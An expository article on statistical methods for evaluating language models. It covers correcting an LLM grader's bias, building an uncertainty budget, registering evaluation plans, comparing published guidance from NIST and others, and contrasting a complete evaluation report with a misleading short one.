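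Comparing models creates a further trap, because it is tempting to audit one model's answers and reuse the correction for the others. A different method from PPI seems to allow this. It estimates the share of right answers that the grader passes (sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it fails (specificity), then solves for the accuracy:

accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

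The denominator, called J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides intervals for a bias-corrected estimate and argues that the estimate stays valid when the audited items differ from the test items, given an assumption about the grader. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumption requires the grader's verdict to depend only on whether the answer is right and not, for example, on which model wrote it.

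Suppose the grader's accuracy differs slightly between two models. Model A answers 70% of items correctly, and the grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 65% on its answers, so it passes 56% of them. Model B answers 75% correctly, but its style makes the grader less accurate, with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, so the grader passes 55% of its answers. Correcting both pass rates with the sensitivity and specificity from A's audit gives estimates of 70% for A and 66.7% for B, which makes the better model appear worse.

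Fiedler found a real case of this reversal on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions the values were closer, 0.40 and 0.52, and the estimates were more reliable. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ kept roughly the stated coverage throughout because it used an audit sample from each model. Using separate samples for two models doubles the human work, but Fiedler's results suggest that skipping them is rarely safe.

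Even a perfect audit corrects only the labels. If a generator wrote the audited items, the result is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on that generator's items, and the bank would still get 92.5%. The "synthetic data" in the title of *AutoEval Done Right* are machine labels on real inputs. For a claim about real use, it is better to have machines label real inputs than generate new items.

### What to register

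Synthetic data gives an evaluator new choices to make after seeing results, because generating another test takes minutes. Besides the usual contents, a registration should therefore fix

- the generator, meaning the exact model version and settings, or the program, its random seed and every template with its number ranges;
- the full prompt, including any example items;
- the filters, who or what applies them, and whose verdict counts when two auditors disagree;
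- the number of templates and of items per template, and the grouping used for the standard error;
- the audit sample, with its size, the random draw, a separate sample for each model, and graders who don't know which model they are grading; and
- the rule for discarding items.

A model under test should not also filter the test items. If GPT-5.5 had been tested in the replication of GSM-Symbolic, it would have been scored only on items it had already classified as clear.

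Evaluators have to finish discarding items before they score any model under test. GSM-Symbolic checked ten versions of every template by hand before scoring, which was sound. But after running all the models, it also reviewed any question that fewer than two of them had answered correctly. Reviewing only failures tends to raise scores. If an item turns out to be faulty after scoring, evaluators should keep it in the registered result and report a corrected score alongside.

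## Combining the uncertainties in one report

A single score can contain errors from the choice of items, the inference engine, the cache and the grader. Measurement scientists list these errors in an uncertainty budget, a table that gives the size of each error and the evidence for that size. They then combine the sizes into one standard error.

### An uncertainty budget

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model can answer its customers' enquiries. The evaluators draw 500 enquiries at random from the past year, and the model answers each one four times. A language model grades the 2,000 answers and passes 79.2% of them. People then grade 500 of these answers, chosen at random, and find that the grader passed 11 wrong answers and failed 5 right ones. The grader's pass rate is therefore about 1.2 percentage points too high (6/500), and the corrected score is 78.0%.

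The evaluators can measure two of the remaining errors by repetition. The averages for the 500 items have a standard deviation of 33.5 points, so the standard error is 33.5/√500 = 1.5 points. This also covers the randomness in the model's answers. The grading correction has a standard error of 0.8 points because it comes from a sample of 500 answers.

They ran only one configuration, so they estimate the third error from published comparisons of engines and hardware. They judge that another sound setup could shift the score by up to 1.7 points in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard deviation is then the range's half-width divided by √3, or about 1.0 point. Measurement scientists call this a Type B estimate, and call one calculated statistically from repeated measurements Type A.

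| Source | Basis | Standard error, in points | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and trials | Measured: spread of 500 item averages | 1.5 | 58% |
| Configuration | Judged: published comparisons | 1.0 | 26% |
| Grading | Measured: human audit of 500 answers | 0.8 | 16% |

If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of squares:

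combined standard error = √(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.8²) = √3.89 ≈ 2.0 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from 74.1% to 81.9%. Simply adding the three errors would give 3.3 points instead of 2.0, which would be right only if they always pushed the score in the same direction.

The budget also helps the evaluators decide what to improve. Testing four times as many enquiries would halve the first error and cut the margin from 3.9 points to 2.9. But even with unlimited enquiries, the other two errors would leave a margin of 2.5 points. Eliminating the grading error would cut the margin only to 3.5.

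The verdict can depend on a judged figure. Suppose the company requires the one-sided 95% lower bound to reach 75%. With the full budget, the bound is 78.0 − 1.645 × 1.97, or 74.8%, and the result is inconclusive. If the evaluators left out the configuration error, the bound would be 75.2% and the model would pass. It would also pass if they set that error at 0.6 points instead of 1.0, and nobody could prove that 0.6 was wrong. Evaluators therefore need to register their judged figures along with the threshold. They can leave out the configuration error only if they limit their claim to the one setup they tested.

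If they measure the configuration error instead, they have to avoid counting the same randomness twice. Suppose they use a different configuration for each of the four trials, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the within-item variance is 0.08, randomness in the answers alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Subtracting the variances leaves √(2.4² − 1.3²), or about 2.0 points, for the configurations. The average over four configurations then has a configuration error of half that, 1.0 point.

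### Known biases and shared errors

The evaluators know that the grader is lenient and roughly by how much, so they subtract 1.2 points from the score and put only the uncertainty of that correction in the budget. If they had left the score at 79.2% and added the 1.2 points to the budget as a fourth error, the interval would run from 74.7% to 83.7%. That is wider than the corrected interval and centred on a number they knew was too high.

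Sometimes an evaluator knows the direction of a bias but not its size. If 3% of a coding agent's trials crashed because they ran out of memory, the crashes could have lowered the score by zero to 3 points. The evaluator can state that range next to the interval. Widening the interval equally on both sides would wrongly suggest that the crashes might have raised the score.

The square-root formula also fails when errors are correlated. Suppose an evaluator averages scores from four benchmarks, each with an item error of 1.5 points, and the same grader marks all four with an unknown bias of about 0.8 points. Treating the four scores as independent gives the average a standard error of 0.85 points. But averaging reduces only the item error, to 0.75 points, because the grader's bias shifts all four scores the same way. The correct standard error is √(0.75² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 points. For two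 errors u₁ and u₂ with correlation ρ, the formula needs an extra term, 2ρu₁u₂, under the square root.

Errors that two models share can also cancel when their scores are compared. Suppose a second model answers the same enquiries, and the configuration shifts both scores equally. If the item errors have a correlation of 0.5 and each model has a separate grading audit, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Combining the two models' total errors as if they were independent would give 2.8 points. A comparison between models therefore needs its own uncertainty budget.

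### What the written guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NIST had not announced a final version by early December.

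The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on that draft. The network, whose ten members include the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, wrote the document mainly for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July 2026.

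*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a narrower standard for developers' reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It concerns the quality of the report, so a developer could still meet it by fully describing a badly designed test.

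| Guidance | Plans made in advance | Uncertainty | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Document what the test should measure and how people will use the results | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Document the protocol settings |
| International network | Define the objective first; the glossary calls preregistration best practice | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Record the model version, provider, prompts, inference settings, code version and known serving details |
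| STREAM | State which results would rule a danger in or out, what would falsify the conclusions, and whether the developer pre-registered this | Uncertainty measures and the number of runs | State the exact model version, the safety measures in force and how testers drew out the model's abilities |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is less specific, at least in the network's one-sentence summary. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity usually means that a result reflects what the evaluator was testing rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity means that results hold under real-world conditions. A developer would need a full record of the configuration to show reproducibility, and would struggle to show internal validity without an interval.

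None of these documents makes registration a clear condition for a credible result. STREAM comes closest, but a developer can meet its requirement by stating that it did not pre-register anything. That statement is still useful because readers then know to treat the conclusions as exploratory. The network describes preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. An organisation could do all of that internally, leaving outsiders with no dated record to check. The network also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so an evaluator could follow all its advice and still choose the pass threshold after seeing the score.

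The documents agree more closely on intervals. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), makes a similar proposal for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Those limits match the Wilson interval, and ISED uses them to describe generalized accuracy.

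ISED adds that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the two intervals overlap. That conclusion is right here, because even if the second model got everything the first did plus four more, two equally good models that differ on four questions would split them four to nothing one time in eight. But overlap is a poor general test. With 1,000 questions per model, scores of 83.0% and 86.5% have overlapping intervals, yet the difference is significant even without pairing the results by question.

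The guidance treats configuration as something to record, and seldom as a source of uncertainty to measure. However, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the NIST draft's warning that prompt format and environmental conditions "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the statistical analysis leaves out. The comment proposes measuring these effects by rewording prompts, reordering data fields and simulating faults such as timeouts. An evaluator could enter the results directly in an uncertainty budget.

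The network warns that a faulty engine or a provider's settings can degrade a model, and advises evaluators to check for this by comparing results on their exploratory set with published scores. But it suggests an exploratory set of only two to five items. A model that normally scores 80% gets all five right about 33% of the time, and one degraded to 60% still does so about 8% of the time. With so few items, evaluators would notice if a model produced gibberish but would probably miss a ten-point drop.

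The network's advice on splitting a benchmark has a similar drawback. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test, though it notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 items, that leaves about 40 to 59 for the final score. For a model scoring 70%, the standard error would be 6 to 7 points, instead of 3.3 with all 198. On a small benchmark, it would usually be better to tune on similar items from elsewhere.

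### What evaluators actually report

Published results fall far short of the guidance. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers public evaluation results and checks what information accompanies them. It covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature, token limit or prompt template. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete.

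When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' reports covered 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and the outside parties' reports covered 16.6%. Readers can seldom compare two reports, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

In the 96.5% figure, a result counts as incomplete if even one setting is missing. The system draws on a shared repository, so a setting that a developer published in a PDF could count as missing if nobody had entered it, which may partly explain the low rates for developers. The figure covers generation settings, not confidence intervals. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left commitments made before a run to preregistration systems, so they don't measure how many evaluators had a plan.

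Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. Chance could account for some of this. If the threshold means five points, two single runs of the same model on a 198-item benchmark would differ by that much about 12% of the time, assuming a within-item variance of 0.1. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in configuration, which readers can't check when the settings aren't reported.

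Even the benchmark's name can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH to the accuracy that the company Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, a smaller set. Comparing that figure with a score on the full MATH benchmark would mean comparing results from different tests.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so the proportion could be different in developers' own reports.

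### A short report and a weaker version

An evaluator can fit the essential information into a few short paragraphs. Here is a report on the invented test of customer enquiries.

> We registered this plan on OSF on 2 November 2026, before any run. The model, model-b-2026-10-20, passes if the one-sided 95% lower bound on its accuracy is at least 75% and fails if the upper bound is below 75%. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Accuracy was 78.0% on 500 randomly drawn customer enquiries, with four trials each, after a 1.2-point correction for a lenient grader. The 95% interval, 74.1% to 81.9%, covers the choice of enquiries, randomness in the answers, grading error and a registered 1.0-point allowance for other engines and hardware. It does not cover other prompts. We used engine version 2.3 on H100 GPUs in BF16, with prompt version 2, temperature 1.0, a 16,000-token limit, the prefix cache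 on and the response cache off. We attach all settings and item-level results. People audited 500 answers instead of the planned 600, which widened the margin by less than 0.1 points. The result is inconclusive, with a one-sided lower bound of 74.8%, so the company keeps its current model, as registered.

The same evaluation could also produce this report:

> Model B scored 79.2% ± 0.9 on 2,000 responses to real customer enquiries, clearing the 75% bar for deployment. We used standard settings.

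Every number in the second report is accurate, yet it turns an inconclusive result into a pass.

| What the weak report leaves out | What this hides |
|---|---|
| The date and wording of the rule | The registered rule required the lower bound, not the score, to reach 75% |
| The grading audit | The evaluators knew the score was about 1.2 points too high |
| The number of separate enquiries | The 2,000 responses came from only 500 enquiries |
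| The meaning of "± 0.9" | It is one standard error, calculated as if all 2,000 responses were independent; the full 95% margin is 3.9 points |
| The model version and settings | Nobody can repeat the test, or tell whether a token limit or a default setting affected the score |
| Deviations | Readers can't tell whether the evaluators changed the plan after seeing results |

Even the longer report leaves out how serious the failures were. An assistant loses a point whether it answers in the wrong format or refunds the wrong amount. Researchers at Princeton University want reports to include the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity as well as the average. When they examined records of AI agents on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules. If the company cares about such errors, it should register a separate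 limit for them. The rule of three would then give the number of trials needed to test that limit.

### Which fields to complete first

Evaluators often have little time or money for these practices. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms they have to fill in by hand. The network considers it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

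Much of the benefit comes from writing down what the evaluators already know, though additional experiments take most of the effort. The list below ranks the fields by value for effort and gives rough time estimates for a test like the one above.

| Order | Field | Extra effort | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold, decision rule and date of filing | An hour | Prevents the evaluator from choosing the rule to fit the result |
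| 2 | Model version, prompt and settings | Minutes, if the harness exports them | Lets others repeat the test and spot faulty settings |
| 3 | Result of every trial, by item | Minutes | Lets others calculate intervals, group related items and compare models on the same items |
| 4 | Interval and what it covers | An hour | Shows whether the result supports the claim |
| 5 | Exclusions and deviations | Minutes, with a log | Shows whether the evaluator followed the plan |
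| 6 | Human audit of a model grader | A day | Finds and corrects grading bias |
| 7 | Runs in a second configuration | Several days | Replaces a judged error with a measured one |

The decision rule comes first because an evaluator can't register a threshold once the score is known. Item-level results rank above the interval because readers can use them to calculate a missing interval, even years later, or to correct a poor one. If the items have to stay secret, the evaluator can still publish a list of item numbers, each marked right or wrong.

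The order depends on the test. When a language model grades open-ended answers, the audit should move to third place, because a biased grader makes both the item-level results and the interval wrong. Auditing 500 short answers at a minute each takes a little over eight hours. For coding agents, memory and time limits belong with the essential settings in second place.

Repeated trials are the hardest expense to avoid, especially when an agent works for hours on each task. They are feasible on at least some agent benchmarks, since Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 frontier models with more than 500 benchmark runs. An evaluator who can run only one trial per item can still report an interval for generalized accuracy.

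Some information, such as questions about making a weapon, is too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The threshold, the number of items and the interval usually reveal nothing an attacker could use, so secrecy is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

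ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. For a tool that only sorts a company's internal mail, the first five fields are probably enough. A developer that cites a test as evidence that a powerful model is safe should complete all seven, because wrongly releasing a dangerous model would be much worse than doing an extra week of work.
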